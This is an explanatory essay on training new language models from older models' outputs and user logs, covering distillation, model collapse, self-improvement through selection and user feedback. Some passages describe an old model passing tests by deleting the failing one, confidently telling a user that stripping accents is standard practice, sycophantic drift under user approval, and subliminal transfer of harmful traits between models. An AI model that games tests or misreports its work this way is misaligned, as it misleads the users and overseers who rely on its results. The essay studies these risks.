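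His test deliberately uses facts that a model can't work out. Its estimates of a model's size can be off by a factor of three, but the trend across models is better supported than any single estimate and agrees with the storage experiments, in which a fixed number of parameters held a fixed amount of information.

The teacher's probabilities probably wouldn't help much with facts that the teacher knows well. For example, after "the package exports in", such a teacher gives nearly all the probability to one encoding, so a student would learn almost as much from the text alone. The probabilities would be more useful for facts the teacher only half knows. If the teacher gives the correct encoding 40% and no other more than 10%, a student could learn the correct answer from seeing the probabilities once, while a single sample would be wrong more often than not.

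### Skills need less text

In the best-known case of passing on a skill through text, from January 2025, DeepSeek trained small models on R1's reasoning. The training set held about 800,000 samples, mostly worked solutions that DeepSeek selected for correctness. The seven-billion-parameter model beat GPT-4o, a much more general model, on several hard mathematics tests. If samples averaged 5,000 tokens, the set came to about four billion tokens, or 0.04% of the ten trillion a large pretraining run might use.

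DeepSeek's report on R1 compares two ways of training a Qwen model with 32 billion parameters. The model scored 47.0% on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition for American school students, when DeepSeek trained it with reinforcement learning and without R1's text. It scored 72.6% when DeepSeek instead fine-tuned it on R1's samples. For this small model, copying a strong model's reasoning worked much better than the reinforcement learning DeepSeek tried.

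It is less clear how much of this skill came from the samples. Qwen's pretraining data already included a lot of mathematics, and the samples may mainly have taught it to use that knowledge in longer, more careful chains of reasoning. That would explain why so little text was enough. It would also mean the method works less well when the student lacks the underlying knowledge.

Developers have since moved towards on-policy distillation, where the teacher scores the student's own text. Goyal and colleagues note that this has outperformed fine-tuning on the teacher's finished text. A log contains only the situations that the old model encountered. A student repairing the accent bug might open the wrong file in its second step. If the old model never did that, the log has no example of how to recover, but a teacher that scores the student's own attempt can correct it at that step. *A Survey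 of On-Policy Distillation for Large Language Models* (2026) notes more generally that the contexts in this method change as the student learns.

This reduces the value of the old model's stored answers. A developer with the old weights can take a user's request from the log, have the new model attempt it, and have the old model compute probabilities along the way. This requires the request but nothing the old model wrote in the original session. This method has limits too. *Scaling Properties of Same-Family On-Policy Distillation* (2026) describes a cap on a teacher's effective strength, beyond which a stronger teacher brings no further benefit.

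Teaching a model new facts can also weaken its existing skills, which matters to a developer that wants to update a model instead of training a new one. In *Updating Parametric Knowledge with Context Distillation Retains Post-Training Capabilities*, Padmanabhan, Gul and Goyal (2026) taught four finished models the contents of invented news stories and biomedical documents. Ordinary fine-tuning on the text lowered the scores of one of them, a seven-billion-parameter Qwen model, by nearly 15 points on a test of following instructions and by over 25 on mathematics.

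Their alternative used the full probabilities and needed no stronger teacher. The teacher was a frozen copy of the same model, which could see the earlier part of a document while predicting the next sentence. The student had to match the teacher's probabilities without seeing the earlier part, which forced it to absorb the contents. This kept both losses below five points and taught the new facts better. Across the models they tested, ordinary fine-tuning did the most damage to the skills that had gained most from post-training. They think the fine-tuning was pushing the models back towards their state before post-training.

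### What distillation improves and harms

In *Distilled Pretraining*, Goyal and colleagues use the teacher's probabilities from the start of training. They first tested whether students benefit only because their teachers have trained on more text. They trained an eight-billion-parameter teacher on a trillion tokens, then trained two one-billion-parameter students on the same tokens, one with the teacher's probabilities and one without. The distilled student still did better on most standard tests, so the teacher contributed something that a student did not learn from the text alone.

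More surprisingly, distillation also made the students' answers more varied. In another experiment, students trained on 125 billion tokens were tested on GSM8K, a set of school math problems. With one attempt per problem, the distilled and ordinary students did about equally well. With 16 attempts, the distilled student solved 27% of the problems and the ordinary one 23%. The distilled student matched a model trained on twice as much data.

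The difference between the two losses could explain this. Many continuations make sense after "I work at", but an ordinary text contains only one. The teacher assigns probabilities to the others too, so the student learns a wider range of plausible continuations, including other ways to start a solution. This matters for later reinforcement learning, which can reward a correct solution only if the model sometimes produces one.

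Distillation harmed the student's ability to use information in the prompt. When student and teacher were trained on the same data, the distilled student did worse than one trained without distillation at finding a detail in a long document, and at answering from a passage that contradicted what it had learned in training. These tasks often require copying an exact word. Training directly on the text treats that word as certain, while an imperfect teacher gives it a probability of perhaps 95% and spreads the rest over wrong words, which trains the student to be slightly unsure about copying.

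The student recovered part of the loss on two of the three tests when training ignored the teacher at the 15% of positions where the teacher's predictions were most certain. A developer might want this correction especially for coding sessions, where the model has to copy file and variable names exactly.

Goyal and colleagues also compared three versions of the same teacher: one fresh from pretraining, one that had learned to follow instructions, and one with further reinforcement learning for reasoning. The student of the third version did best, even on general language tests. The researchers had expected the first version to be a more natural teacher for pretraining, and several developers had used such teachers. The result suggests that a successor can learn during pretraining some of the skill its predecessor gained in post-training. However, the students had only one billion parameters,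 and nobody has published the same comparison for a frontier model.

### When a teacher stops being worth its cost

A better teacher doesn't always produce a better student. Busbridge, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Scaling Laws*, trained students and teachers with between 143 million and 12.6 billion parameters, on up to 512 billion tokens, and fitted a formula for the student's prediction error. Simplified, it is

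student's loss = L + g · (A / Nᵃ + B / Dᵇ)ᶜ.

L is the teacher's loss, N is the number of parameters in the student, and D is the number of tokens the student trains on. The other letters are constants, except for g, which grows as the teacher improves. A better teacher therefore lowers the first term and raises the second. The student benefits at first, but past a certain point the teacher's predictions become so hard to imitate that the student's loss goes up.

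The formula also predicts when distillation is worth the extra computation. Training a student takes about three times as much computation per token as running a teacher of the same size, so using an existing teacher adds about a third to the total. Busbridge and colleagues found that this can be worthwhile up to a certain amount of training computation, which is higher for larger students. Beyond that amount, ordinary training on text does as well or better. If the developer has to train the teacher first and will use it for only one student, ordinary training is always better.

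A predecessor is a very favourable case, because the developer has already trained it to serve customers. If the company saved the model's output probabilities while it was answering them, training the successor would require no further compute for the teacher. But a frontier successor may train on more than ten trillion tokens, about 20 times the largest amount in these experiments, and with long training, ordinary text catches up with a teacher's outputs. Nobody outside the companies knows whether frontier runs are long enough for this to happen.

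Goyal and colleagues object to how this comparison accounts for the teacher's computation. Developers can compute a teacher's probabilities on cheaper hardware or save them during the teacher's own training. If good text is scarce, they also can't simply use the teacher's share of the computation to train on more of it. The disagreement is about whether data or computation will be the tighter constraint. If data is, distillation is worth more than the scaling law alone suggests.

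In *Strong Teacher Not Needed?*, Lu and Liu (2026) tested a situation closer to that of a developer whose best available teacher is last year's smaller model. They trained 24 teachers and used each to help train a student with 1.7 billion parameters on 50 billion tokens. The student learned from a mixture of the ordinary text loss and the teacher's probabilities. Here are the gains in the student's average accuracy on 15 tests with some of the teachers, compared with a student that had no teacher.

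| Teacher's training | 0.7 billion parameters | 1.7 billion | 3.8 billion | 8 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 billion tokens | 1.3% | 1.4% | 2.6% | 4.3% |
| 300 billion tokens | 1.5% | 4.3% | 3.5% | 2.8% |

The smallest teacher in the first row was weaker than the student in every respect but still helped it slightly. The eight-billion-parameter teacher became less useful with more training, even though it became a better model. When Lu and Liu used a 0.7-billion-parameter teacher for a much larger student of eight billion parameters, with equal training for both, the student's accuracy fell by 0.3%. A 3.8-billion-parameter teacher still gave that student a gain of 1.8%.

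These gains are relative, so a 1.3% gain on an accuracy of about 40% is only about half a percentage point. The results also conflict with those of Busbridge and colleagues, who found that the teacher's loss alone determined how well the student predicted text. Lu and Liu agree for text like the training data. But on other text and on practical tests, they found that smaller teachers with worse losses could be more helpful, so a developer who chose a teacher by its loss alone might choose badly.

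### What happens over many generations

If each model trained only on the previous one's output, the losses would accumulate. Suppose a model mentions the accounting package once in ten million answers, and the developer trains its successor on only ten million of those answers. There is a 37% chance that none of them mentions the package, in which case neither the successor nor any later model learns of it. If some do mention it, the next model may mention it more or less often than the last, by chance. Assuming that each model reproduces the frequencies in its training data exactly, about 73% of facts that start out this rare are gone after five generations and 84% after ten.

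This is the simplest form of model collapse. In *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, Shumailov and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned a small language model on text from an encyclopaedia, then repeatedly fine-tuned new copies, each on text generated by the one before. Quality fell with each generation. They describe an early stage, in which the rare parts of the distribution disappear, and a later one, in which the output barely resembles the original data. Chance in sampling is one cause, but each model also makes errors of its own, which become training data for the next. When they kept a tenth of the original text in every generation, quality fell much less.

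Gerstgrasser and colleagues argued in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (2024) that the usual experiment is unrealistic because it discards the old data at each generation. They instead kept the real data and added each generation's output to it. For linear regression, a simple statistical model, they proved that the error grows in proportion to the number of generations if each dataset replaces the last, but never exceeds π²/6 (about 1.6) times its starting value if the datasets accumulate. Their experiments with small language models and image generators also showed no collapse when the data accumulated.

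Commercial training looks much more like the second case. OpenAI and Anthropic both list web crawls alongside synthetic data and customers' conversations, and filtering removes many of a model's errors before its successor is trained on them. So there is little reason to expect user logs to cause a general collapse. But keeping the real data protects rare facts only because the original corpus still contains them. If an important source disappears from the web, or generated text crowds it out of later crawls, adding more conversations won't bring it back.

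### Faults that pass through unrelated text

*Subliminal Learning* (Cloud et al., 2025) found that a model can pass on a trait through text that shows no sign of it, so filtering a log for quality won't always remove a bad trait. The researchers gave a teacher model a trait, such as a fondness for owls, and had it write sequences of numbers. They removed anything that didn't fit the required format, then fine-tuned a student model on the rest. The student became more likely to name the owl as its favourite animal. In another version, the teacher had learned to give harmful answers, and its student began to give some too, even though the researchers had removed numbers with sinister associations.

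The effect depended on teacher and student starting from the same base model or very similar ones. A short calculation shows why. Let Δ be the small change in the weights that gave the teacher its trait. On a given text, this changes the outputs by about JΔ, where J is a table of how strongly each output responds to each weight. Training the student to match those outputs, with a squared-error loss, moves its weights in the direction JᵀJΔ. The overlap between this direction and the teacher's own change is

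Δᵀ · JᵀJΔ = |JΔ|²,

which can't be negative. A small first step therefore never moves the student away from the teacher's weights, whatever the text is about, and it usually moves the student closer. Cloud and colleagues prove a more general result of this kind. If the student starts from different weights, the argument fails, because the same change to its outputs may require quite different changes inside.

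The risk for successive commercial models depends on whether they share a base model. OpenAI describes GPT-6 Astra as neither a modification nor a fine-tune of an earlier model, so hidden traits are less likely to have reached it through text from GPT-5.6. The risk is greater within a single generation, when a developer merges several specialist models that share a base or trains a model further on the outputs of its own internal version. In those cases, removing the bad answers may not be enough, and the developer would have to test the finished student model for the teacher's faults.

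Ordinary faults can pass between any two models. Busbridge and colleagues warn that a student can inherit a teacher's bias even if its training text is unbiased, because the teacher's probabilities are biased. Text can also carry faults. If the old model got the accent bug's tests to pass by deleting the one that failed, and the filter checked only whether the tests passed, the new model would learn from that session to delete tests.

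## Can the new model become better than the one it learned from?

A new model usually surpasses its predecessor, if only because the developer trains it with more computation and more text. It is less obvious that the predecessor's own answers can help, because a model that copies them perfectly makes the same mistakes just as often. For the new model to surpass the old one by learning from its answers, the developer has to improve on them. The developer can average out the errors across many answers, let the old model use more computation on each answer, keep only the successful ones, or add information from people and tools.

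### Averaging out mistakes

Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Transcendence*, prove that copying alone has a ceiling. Suppose k experts supply equal numbers of answers, and a student learns to reproduce the mixture exactly. If R(i) is the average score of expert i, the student's average score is

R(student) = [R(1) + R(2) + … + R(k)] / k,

which can't be higher than the best expert's. With a single teacher, the student's score simply equals the teacher's.

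The student can get past this ceiling by choosing its likeliest answer more often than the old model did. A setting called temperature controls this. At a temperature of 1, a language model picks each option with the probability it has assigned to it, and near zero it almost always picks the likeliest. Suppose the old model names the right encoding for the accent bug 40% of the time, and no wrong encoding more than 10% of the time. A faithful copy is right 40% of the time at a temperature of 1 and nearly always near zero. But if the old model names one particular wrong encoding 50% of the time, the copy is nearly always wrong at low temperature. Lowering the temperature is like taking the most common answer from many attempts, so it removes errors that vary between attempts but makes a consistent error more frequent.

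Zhang and colleagues tested this with chess. They trained small models, with 50 million parameters, on Lichess games, and capped the player ratings in each model's training data. The models learned only from lists of moves and results. Near zero temperature, the models capped at 1,000 and 1,300 both played at a level of roughly 1,500. For the model capped at 1,000, lowering the temperature raised the share of moves that matched a strong chess engine's first choice from 23% to 30%. Much of the benefit came from a small number of positions, which makes sense if weak players blunder at different moments and most would have avoided any given blunder.

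A third model, trained on games by players rated up to 1,500, did not surpass them. The researchers suspect that these players' moves were less varied, so there was less random error to average out. They also say their results are not evidence that a model can find solutions beyond those of human experts. *A Taxonomy of Transcendence* (Abreu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes this averaging from two other ways a model can surpass its sources, skill selection and skill generalization, and finds that several kinds of diversity in the data help.

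The chess result applies only partly to successive language models. One predecessor's answers are probably less diverse than games by many thousands of people, since the same weights produce the same misconceptions across conversations. The old model also has a temperature setting, unlike a human player. If its developer could get the same improvement by lowering that setting, the new model has no advantage over the old one.

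### Spending more computation, then copying the result

The Go program AlphaGo Zero, from 2017, is the standard example of a system that improved far beyond its starting point by training on its own output. Forethought's *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) describes how it worked. Given a board position, a neural network quickly estimated which moves were promising and who would win. During training, two copies of the network played 25,000 games against each other, and before each move a search program called the network thousands of times to look ahead. The moves chosen after searching were better than the network's first guesses, so the developers trained the network to predict those moves and the winners of the games. This made the network stronger, which improved the next round of searching.

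After 40 days and 29 million games, the network could no longer improve its predictions of what the search would choose. With search, the system had an estimated Elo rating of 5,185, compared with 3,739 for the version that had beaten the champion Lee Sedol and the low 3,000s for the best human players. (A lead of 400 Elo points corresponds to an expected score of about 91%.) Without any search, the final network was still rated 3,055, about the level of a human professional. It had learned much of what the search had found. DeepMind (2017), which built the system, described it as learning from itself, the strongest player in the world.

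The successor AlphaZero used the same design to learn chess and shogi as well as Go. But according to *Learning to Play* (2026), a network trained on one game can't play another well.

Go also has two features that most requests to a chatbot lack: the rules settle who won, and more search reliably finds better moves. Forethought considers a version for language models, in which a model reasons at length, the next model learns to give the final answer directly, and the cycle repeats. It calls this plausible but uncertain, because the process might level off quickly, take too long at each step, or require ever larger models.

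gwern's *AI Cannibalism Can Be Good*, a 2025 essay, uses AlphaZero in a broader defence of training on older models' text. He gives several reasons why such text can be valuable. It is part of the historical record, and a new model should be able to recognise it and treat it with suspicion. It can preserve information that the developer no longer has, such as deleted training data or a user's private documents. People add information when they select, correct or comment on it. And it can contain the results of computation that the new model would otherwise have to repeat.

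Preserving old information can at best stop a successor from falling behind. The argument that it can surpass its predecessor relies on selection and computation. gwern argues that no real model extracts everything its data implies, in reply to the common objection that a model's output can't teach anything that wasn't in its training data because processing data can't add information to it. The games of Stockfish, a powerful chess engine, contain no information beyond the rules of chess, but a model trained on them can learn to play fairly well without searching.

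This reply is right, and AlphaGo Zero is good evidence for it. The essay is less convincing when it says that picking the best of n answers and training on them makes a model as smart as an ensemble of n copies of itself. A model that solves a task on 20% of independent attempts will succeed at least once in 16 attempts 97% of the time. But if there is no way to tell which attempts succeeded, one picked at random is still right only 20% of the time. The essay says the old text has to be used "correctly", and much of the difficulty is in doing that.

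Experiments with code give mixed evidence on whether a checker is necessary. In *Self-Verified Distillation* (2026), a Qwen model with four billion parameters got worse at programming after training on its own unfiltered solutions. When it trained only on solutions that passed its own checks, its scores on two versions of LiveCodeBench, a programming test, rose by 4.2 and 6.7 points under the best settings.

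By contrast, *Embarrassingly Simple Self-Distillation Improves Code Generation* (Zhang, Bai and colleagues, 2026) reports that six models from three families improved on LiveCodeBench after training on their own raw solutions. The training used no checker, no other teacher and no reinforcement learning. But the researchers chose the temperature for generating the solutions and cut off unlikely tokens, so the training text wasn't an ordinary sample of the models' output. This may have removed some random errors, as in the chess experiment, but it couldn't have identified mistakes about programming that the models make consistently.

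### The arithmetic of selection

Suppose an old model attempts a million different tasks and solves 20% of them. The developer can filter the answers with an automatic checker, such as program tests, that accepts 95% of right answers and 5% of wrong ones. Or the developer can keep the answers that users approved. Assume users approve 60% of right answers and 40% of wrong ones, because they often can't tell which are right.

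| Filter | Right answers kept | Wrong answers kept | Total kept | Share right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 200,000 | 800,000 | 1,000,000 | 20% |
| Checker | 190,000 | 40,000 | 230,000 | 83% |
| User approval | 120,000 | 320,000 | 440,000 | 27% |

User approval leaves nearly twice as many records as the checker, but most of them are wrong. The reason is easiest to see in terms of odds. If a filter accepts a fraction a of right answers and a fraction b of wrong ones, then

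odds of being right after filtering = odds before × a / b.

The odds that an answer is right start at 1 to 4. The checker's approval multiplies them by 19, and a user's approval by only 1.5. In gwern's terms, a checker's verdict adds about 0.49 bits of information about whether the answer is right, and a user's adds about 0.02.

A developer could combine many users' verdicts on the same answer. If the users judged independently, keeping only the answers that all eight of eight users approved would give data that was 87% right, slightly more accurate than the checker's, but would keep fewer than 2% of the right answers. But users who read the same convincing explanation don't judge independently.

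The formula also shows that a fixed filter works worst on the hardest tasks, where a new model has the most to learn. If the old model solves 1% of a group of tasks, only 16% of the data that passes the same checker will be correct.

A model trained on data that is 83% right will not necessarily solve 83% of new tasks. The result depends on how the old model's successes were spread across tasks, as two extreme cases show. Suppose first that the old model has a 20% chance of solving every task. Its failures are then due to chance, and the accepted answers include correct solutions to every kind of task. A new model that learned to answer as the accepted records do would be right 83% of the time. Now suppose instead that the old model always solves a fifth of the tasks and never solves the rest. The log contains the same 190,000 right answers, but they all come from tasks that the old model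 already solved every time. The remaining tasks contribute only the 40,000 wrong answers that the checker accepted. A new model that learned from these records would still solve 20% of new tasks, unless something in the easy solutions also helped with the hard ones.

Real tasks fall between these extremes, and extra attempts help with some of them. If the old model solves a task once in 100 attempts on average, 100 attempts have a 63% chance of including at least one success. If it never solves the task, more attempts won't produce a right answer for the new model to learn from.

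*The Verifier is the Curriculum* (2026) measured how much the share of correct training examples matters for code. A model repeatedly wrote programs, the researchers ran them as a check, and the model trained on those that passed. As the share of correct programs rose from 25% to 100%, the model improved at a roughly steady rate on tasks it hadn't trained on. Applying a strict check to 8 candidates worked better than applying a looser one to 32. On this evidence, the 230,000 records from the checker would be considerably more useful for training than the 440,000 from users.

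Training on successes may also make a model more reliable without improving its best results. In one experiment in *Continually self-improving AI* (2026), a Qwen model proposed ideas for AI research, an automated system tested them, and reinforcement learning rewarded the ideas that worked well. The average result improved, but the best result did not.

### Five generations of planning puzzles

Corrêa and colleagues trained a small Qwen model on its own correct solutions to planning problems. Their experiment is the closest published test of models learning from their predecessors over several generations. They intended it to simulate deployment, with the validator that picked out correct solutions standing in for users who share only the answers that worked.

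The tasks varied widely in difficulty. Blocksworld tasks had two to ten blocks and Rovers tasks had one to five vehicles. In the third domain, Sokoban, an agent pushes one to seven boxes through a maze and cannot pull them back. The model received the domain's rules, the task and two worked examples from unrelated domains, then wrote out its reasoning and a plan. A standard plan-checking program tested each plan.

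If several generations had solved the same task, the researchers kept only the shortest plan and broke ties by choosing the one with less reasoning. This imitates users who prefer simple solutions. Keeping several solutions for each task, or breaking ties at random, gave worse results.

The main text describes each generation as a fine-tuned version of the one before, but according to the appendix, the researchers fine-tuned the original Qwen model each time, using the correct answers from all earlier generations. This makes the experiment more relevant to commercial models, because improvements could pass from one generation to the next only through the saved answers.

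This table gives the average number of tasks solved, out of 1,000 in each domain, over three runs.

| Generation | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blocksworld | 52 | 110 | 132 | 149 | 142 | 154 |
| Rovers | 41 | 131 | 201 | 207 | 192 | 206 |
| Sokoban | 33 | 58 | 73 | 80 | 94 | 97 |
| Blocksworld, keeping wrong answers | 52 | 71 | 82 | 84 | 84 | 79 |

Most of the improvement came in the first three generations. When the researchers continued to ten generations, they saw smaller gains and no sign of model collapse, though they don't claim that selection prevents it.

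The last row shows how much selection contributed. The fifth generation trained with selection saw just 356 answers, all correct, yet solved nearly twice as many tasks as the one trained without it, which saw 4,017 answers. Only about 9% of those were right, judging by the earlier generations' average scores. It is a little surprising that the model improved at all without selection. The researchers suggest that even wrong answers taught it the format of the puzzles and made it better at following instructions.

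Much of the improvement was in consistency. The original model solved 41 Rovers tasks in an average run, but it solved only one task in all three runs. The fifth-generation model solved 105 tasks every time. So on many tasks the original model was in something like the lucky case above, where it sometimes found a solution and selection could make it succeed more often.

But later generations also solved harder tasks. In Blocksworld, the original model mostly found plans of up to 20 steps, while the fifth generation found many of up to 35. When two generations solved the same task, their plans were often the same length, so the later models weren't just taking longer routes. The researchers think solutions to easy tasks taught the model steps it could combine on harder ones. A model that can move one box in Sokoban might learn from its own solutions to move two, and then three. If so, a successor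 may solve a task that its predecessor never solved, even with no solution to it in the training data, and then add one for the next generation.

The model was trained and tested on the same tasks, so it might have memorised some of the solutions, but memorisation seems to have been limited. At most one answer was saved per task, so the 356 training answers for Blocksworld covered 356 of the 1,000 tasks. The fifth generation solved about 154 tasks, which means it failed on more than half of those for which it had trained on a correct plan. Training only on correct answers therefore still gave a modest success rate of 15%. These results don't show how well the model would do on new puzzles.

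### Selection as a hidden reward

Corrêa and colleagues also argue that this process is a form of reinforcement learning, even if nobody designed a reward. Their proof compares it with REINFORCE, one of the simplest reinforcement learning methods. REINFORCE has the model write N answers, gives each a reward R, and changes the weights in the direction

(1/N) · Σ R(i) · ∇ log π(i),

where π(i) is the probability the model gave to answer i, and ∇ log π(i) is the change in the weights that would raise that probability fastest. If R is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, the wrong answers drop out of the sum. What remains is the direction in which ordinary fine-tuning on the right answers would move the weights, multiplied by the share of answers that were right. Discarding an answer therefore has the same effect as giving it a reward of zero.

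Answers from earlier generations complicate this slightly, because they count for more if the older model was more likely than the current one to write them, and for less if it was less likely. The match is also exact only for a single update on answers the current model has just written, whereas fine-tuning makes many updates on a fixed set. Still, the general point is sound and fairly standard. *Self-Improvement of Large Language Models* (2026), an overview of the field, also classifies majority voting and keeping only answers that pass a test as implicit rewards.

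In the puzzle experiment, the implicit reward is for producing a valid plan, preferably a short one. In a log of customer conversations, it is for whatever gets a conversation through the filter. If the developer keeps the conversations that users liked, it trains the new model to be liked.

The experiment does not show whether real users would select accurately enough for this to work, because its validator never accepted a wrong plan and no user is that reliable. The starting model was also very weak, solving only 3% to 5% of the tasks, so it had plenty of easy mistakes to correct. *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners* (Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp, 2025) found that the best commercial models compete with specialised planning software, and a successor to one of those models might gain much less from the same training. Nobody appears to have published a direct replication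 with real users or with a frontier model, although the code experiments support the finding that accurate selection lets a model improve on its own answers.

### When the filter rewards persuasion

Suppose the old model fixes the accent bug by stripping the accents from every name, and confidently tells the user that this is standard practice. The program stops crashing and the user thanks the model. The conversation then enters the training data as a success, even though the company's records now list Zoë Núñez as Zoe Nunez.

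Errors like this one can spread faster than right answers. This example still assumes that users approve 60% of right answers and 40% of wrong ones, but now a tenth of the wrong answers are persuasive. Users approve 85% of the persuasive errors and 35% of the others, which still averages 40%. Each successor trains only on approved answers and reproduces their mix of right answers, persuasive errors and other errors on new tasks. These invented numbers give the following results for each generation.

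| Generation | Right | Persuasive but wrong | Other wrong | User approval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 8% | 72% | 44% |
| 1 | 27% | 15% | 57% | 50% |
| 3 | 35% | 40% | 25% | 64% |
| 5 | 28% | 65% | 7% | 74% |

The models improve at first because users reject enough of the obvious errors. After the third generation, persuasive errors replace correct answers as well as obvious errors, and accuracy falls. User approval rises throughout, so a developer that judged its models by approval would think they were still improving.

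No commercial developer trains this way, since they all combine many sources of data and several kinds of checks. But the sycophantic GPT-4o update showed that user ratings can contribute to a similar failure even alongside other reward signals. Corrêa and colleagues warn that the implicit reward from users could work against a model's safety training, and that biases in the people or systems that select the answers could accumulate over generations. They didn't test either possibility.

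A checker that ignores the model's explanation removes most persuasive errors. If the approved answers in this example also had to pass the checker from the earlier calculation, persuasive errors would fall from 8% to under 3% in one generation, and 88% of the remaining answers would be right. A test that compares the stored name with the original would catch the missing accents, whatever the model said about standard practice. No such test exists for career advice, so a developer that relies on users' approval of that advice has little protection against answers that are merely convincing.

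## What do users add that a developer cannot generate itself?

A developer can sample its old model without any users, so anything else in the conversation logs has to come from users. They choose the tasks, supply files and context, correct mistakes, and find out whether an answer works.

Two experiments suggest that the old answers can even be worthless. Both use WildChat, a public collection of more than a million conversations with ChatGPT, whose users got free access in return for sharing them. Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions*, fine-tuned a Qwen model with four billion parameters on the answers in a curated part of WildChat. Its score fell from 81.9 to 73.2 on IFEval, which tests how well a model follows precise instructions, and from 58.1 to 51.2 on MMLU-Pro, which tests knowledge. Some of the answers came from the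 much older GPT-3.5, and users had expressed some dissatisfaction in more than half of the conversations.

Jin, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction*, discarded ChatGPT's answers to avoid training on them, and had a Llama model write new ones to fit the users' messages. A user's complaint about the original answer may not apply to the new one, but training on the result still improved the model considerably.

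### Tasks and their surroundings

A developer can invent tasks, or have a model invent them, but it has to guess what people want. The accent bug might come from a customer list that someone exported from an old accounting package, edited in a spreadsheet and emailed to a colleague whose computer uses a different language. A developer could make up this situation too, but somebody would have to think of it.

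Jin and colleagues compared the variety of requests in WildChat with that in two widely used sets of annotated training data. They converted 500 examples from each into vectors that represent their meaning, then measured the average distance between pairs. WildChat's real requests were the most varied, scoring 0.865, though one of the annotated sets scored nearly as high, at 0.848. The other scored 0.751. The number of users also mattered, since a model trained on conversations from 1,268 users did better than one trained on the same amount of data from ten.

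People on different services also ask for different things. Suh and Chang (2026), in *Dataset Signatures in Human-LLM Interactions and User Modeling*, trained a classifier to identify which of seven public datasets a conversation came from, using only the user's messages. It was right 53% of the time, against 14% for random guessing. In a test with three of the datasets, accuracy was 69% using only the opening request and 73% using all the user's messages. When they selected conversations so that pairs of datasets matched in topic, purpose, length and type of follow-up, accuracy fell by only three to six percentage points. A developer that copied the mix of topics from a rival's published usage statistics would miss most of these differences.

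A developer doesn't need an enormous log to learn what people commonly ask for. If one request in a thousand is of a certain kind, a million conversations contain about 1,000 examples, enough to estimate how common it is to within about 6%. A billion conversations would narrow the error to 0.2%, but the extra precision has little practical use. The larger log is more useful for finding tasks that come up once in a million conversations, since the smaller log contains only one example of each on average.

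A company without customers could try simulated users, models trained to play the user's part. Suh and Chang trained one on each of several datasets and had them talk to the same assistant with the same goals. A classifier could still identify from the conversations which dataset each simulated user had learned from. When they used the simulated users to compare assistants, the size of the gap also depended on the dataset. Simulated users therefore reproduce the habits of a particular group of people, and a company that built them from public conversations might prepare its model for the wrong customers.

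The most direct way to test what real requests add would be to train one model on them and another on the same number of invented ones. Jin and colleagues did not do this, so their results don't show how much of the improvement depended on the requests being real.

### Corrections

An accountant who has used the same accounting software for ten years may know that it exports files in an unusual encoding, and can tell the old model so in one sentence. If the model doesn't already know this, the developer can't reliably get the fact by running the model, even a million times.

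Users correct models often. When Jin and colleagues had GPT-4o classify the messages in WildChat, it labeled 27% of them as users retrying a request with feedback, such as a clarification or complaint. Among messages after the fifth in a conversation, the share was 83%. Only about 1% of messages expressed praise or satisfaction, so a developer that kept only conversations with explicit praise would discard most of the feedback.

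Kleine Buening and colleagues propose a way to learn from these replies without first labelling them as positive or negative. The model processes the old answer twice, once with only the conversation that led up to it and once with the user's next message added as a hint. For each token in the answer, the method calculates

A = log p(token, given the conversation and the reply) − log p(token, given the conversation).

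Suppose the old answer reads the customer file as Latin-1, and the user replies that the names are now garbled. The model gives Latin-1 a probability of 0.6 at that point without the reply, and 0.1 with it. A is therefore log(0.1/0.6), or −1.79, and training makes the model less likely to choose Latin-1 in this situation. If the user instead asks about something unrelated, the two probabilities are nearly equal and the model learns almost nothing. This is a form of distillation in which the teacher is the same model after it has seen the user's reply.

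They trained an eight-billion-parameter Qwen model this way on 14,000 conversations from the curated part of WildChat. Its score on AlpacaEval 2.0, in which a judge model compares answers with a reference, rose from 49.3 to 51.9, and its score on a set of difficult mathematics and coding requests rose from 14.0 to 15.5. When they used randomly chosen conversations instead, the AlpacaEval score rose only to 50.7, and the score on the difficult requests fell to 13.4. These gains are small, but 14,000 conversations is a tiny amount of data for a commercial developer.

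Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025) were less optimistic in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*. They took answers that users had complained about and had a stronger model write two replacements for each, one using the complaint and one from the original request alone. A reward model preferred the answer written with the complaint only 19% of the time when it hadn't seen the complaint, and only 48% of the time when it had. Training on the content of the complaints helped on short questions but not on longer, more complex ones. They also found a problem with praise, which often came from people encouraging a model to break its own safety rules.

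Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026) argue in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* that such comparisons are biased, because judge models tend to miss the same mistakes as the models they judge. They had Gemini 3 Flash plant errors, such as naming the wrong software library, in good answers to 500 hard requests. Gemini 3 Flash and a smaller model, Qwen3-8B, then tried to improve the answers, with or without simulated user feedback that explained the fix. The table shows how often they succeeded, along with results for 1,000 real complaints.

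| Model and task | Without feedback | With feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash, planted errors | 86% | 96% |
| Qwen3-8B, planted errors | 43% | 78% |
| Gemini 3 Flash, real complaints | 70% | 89% |
| Qwen3-8B, real complaints | 26% | 53% |

They then asked a stronger Gemini model to choose between the two versions for each real complaint that Gemini 3 Flash had resolved only with feedback. In just 34% of cases, it preferred the version that resolved the complaint. So a developer that used a model to judge whether feedback helped could wrongly conclude that it didn't.

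The results for real complaints are less convincing than those for planted errors. An answer succeeded if it did what the user's complaint had asked for, but only one of the two versions came from a model that had read the complaint. Human checkers also agreed only weakly with the automatic scoring of these cases. Cohen's kappa, where 0 means agreement no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement, was 0.24 for real complaints and 0.81 for planted errors.

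Don-Yehiya and colleagues speculate that user feedback contains information missing from a model's weights, which distillation and self-improvement therefore couldn't supply. This seems right for facts like the accountant's. But the stronger model found most of the planted errors without help and gained only 9 percentage points from feedback, compared with 35 for the weaker one. As models improve, developers will probably need users less to catch ordinary mistakes and more to supply information the models have no other way to get.

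About half of the feedback that Don-Yehiya and colleagues examined applied only to the person who gave it. Their example is a user who asks for a pasta recipe and then says it should be vegan. A successor that learned from this to give everyone vegan recipes would be worse.

### Corrections compared with simply trying again

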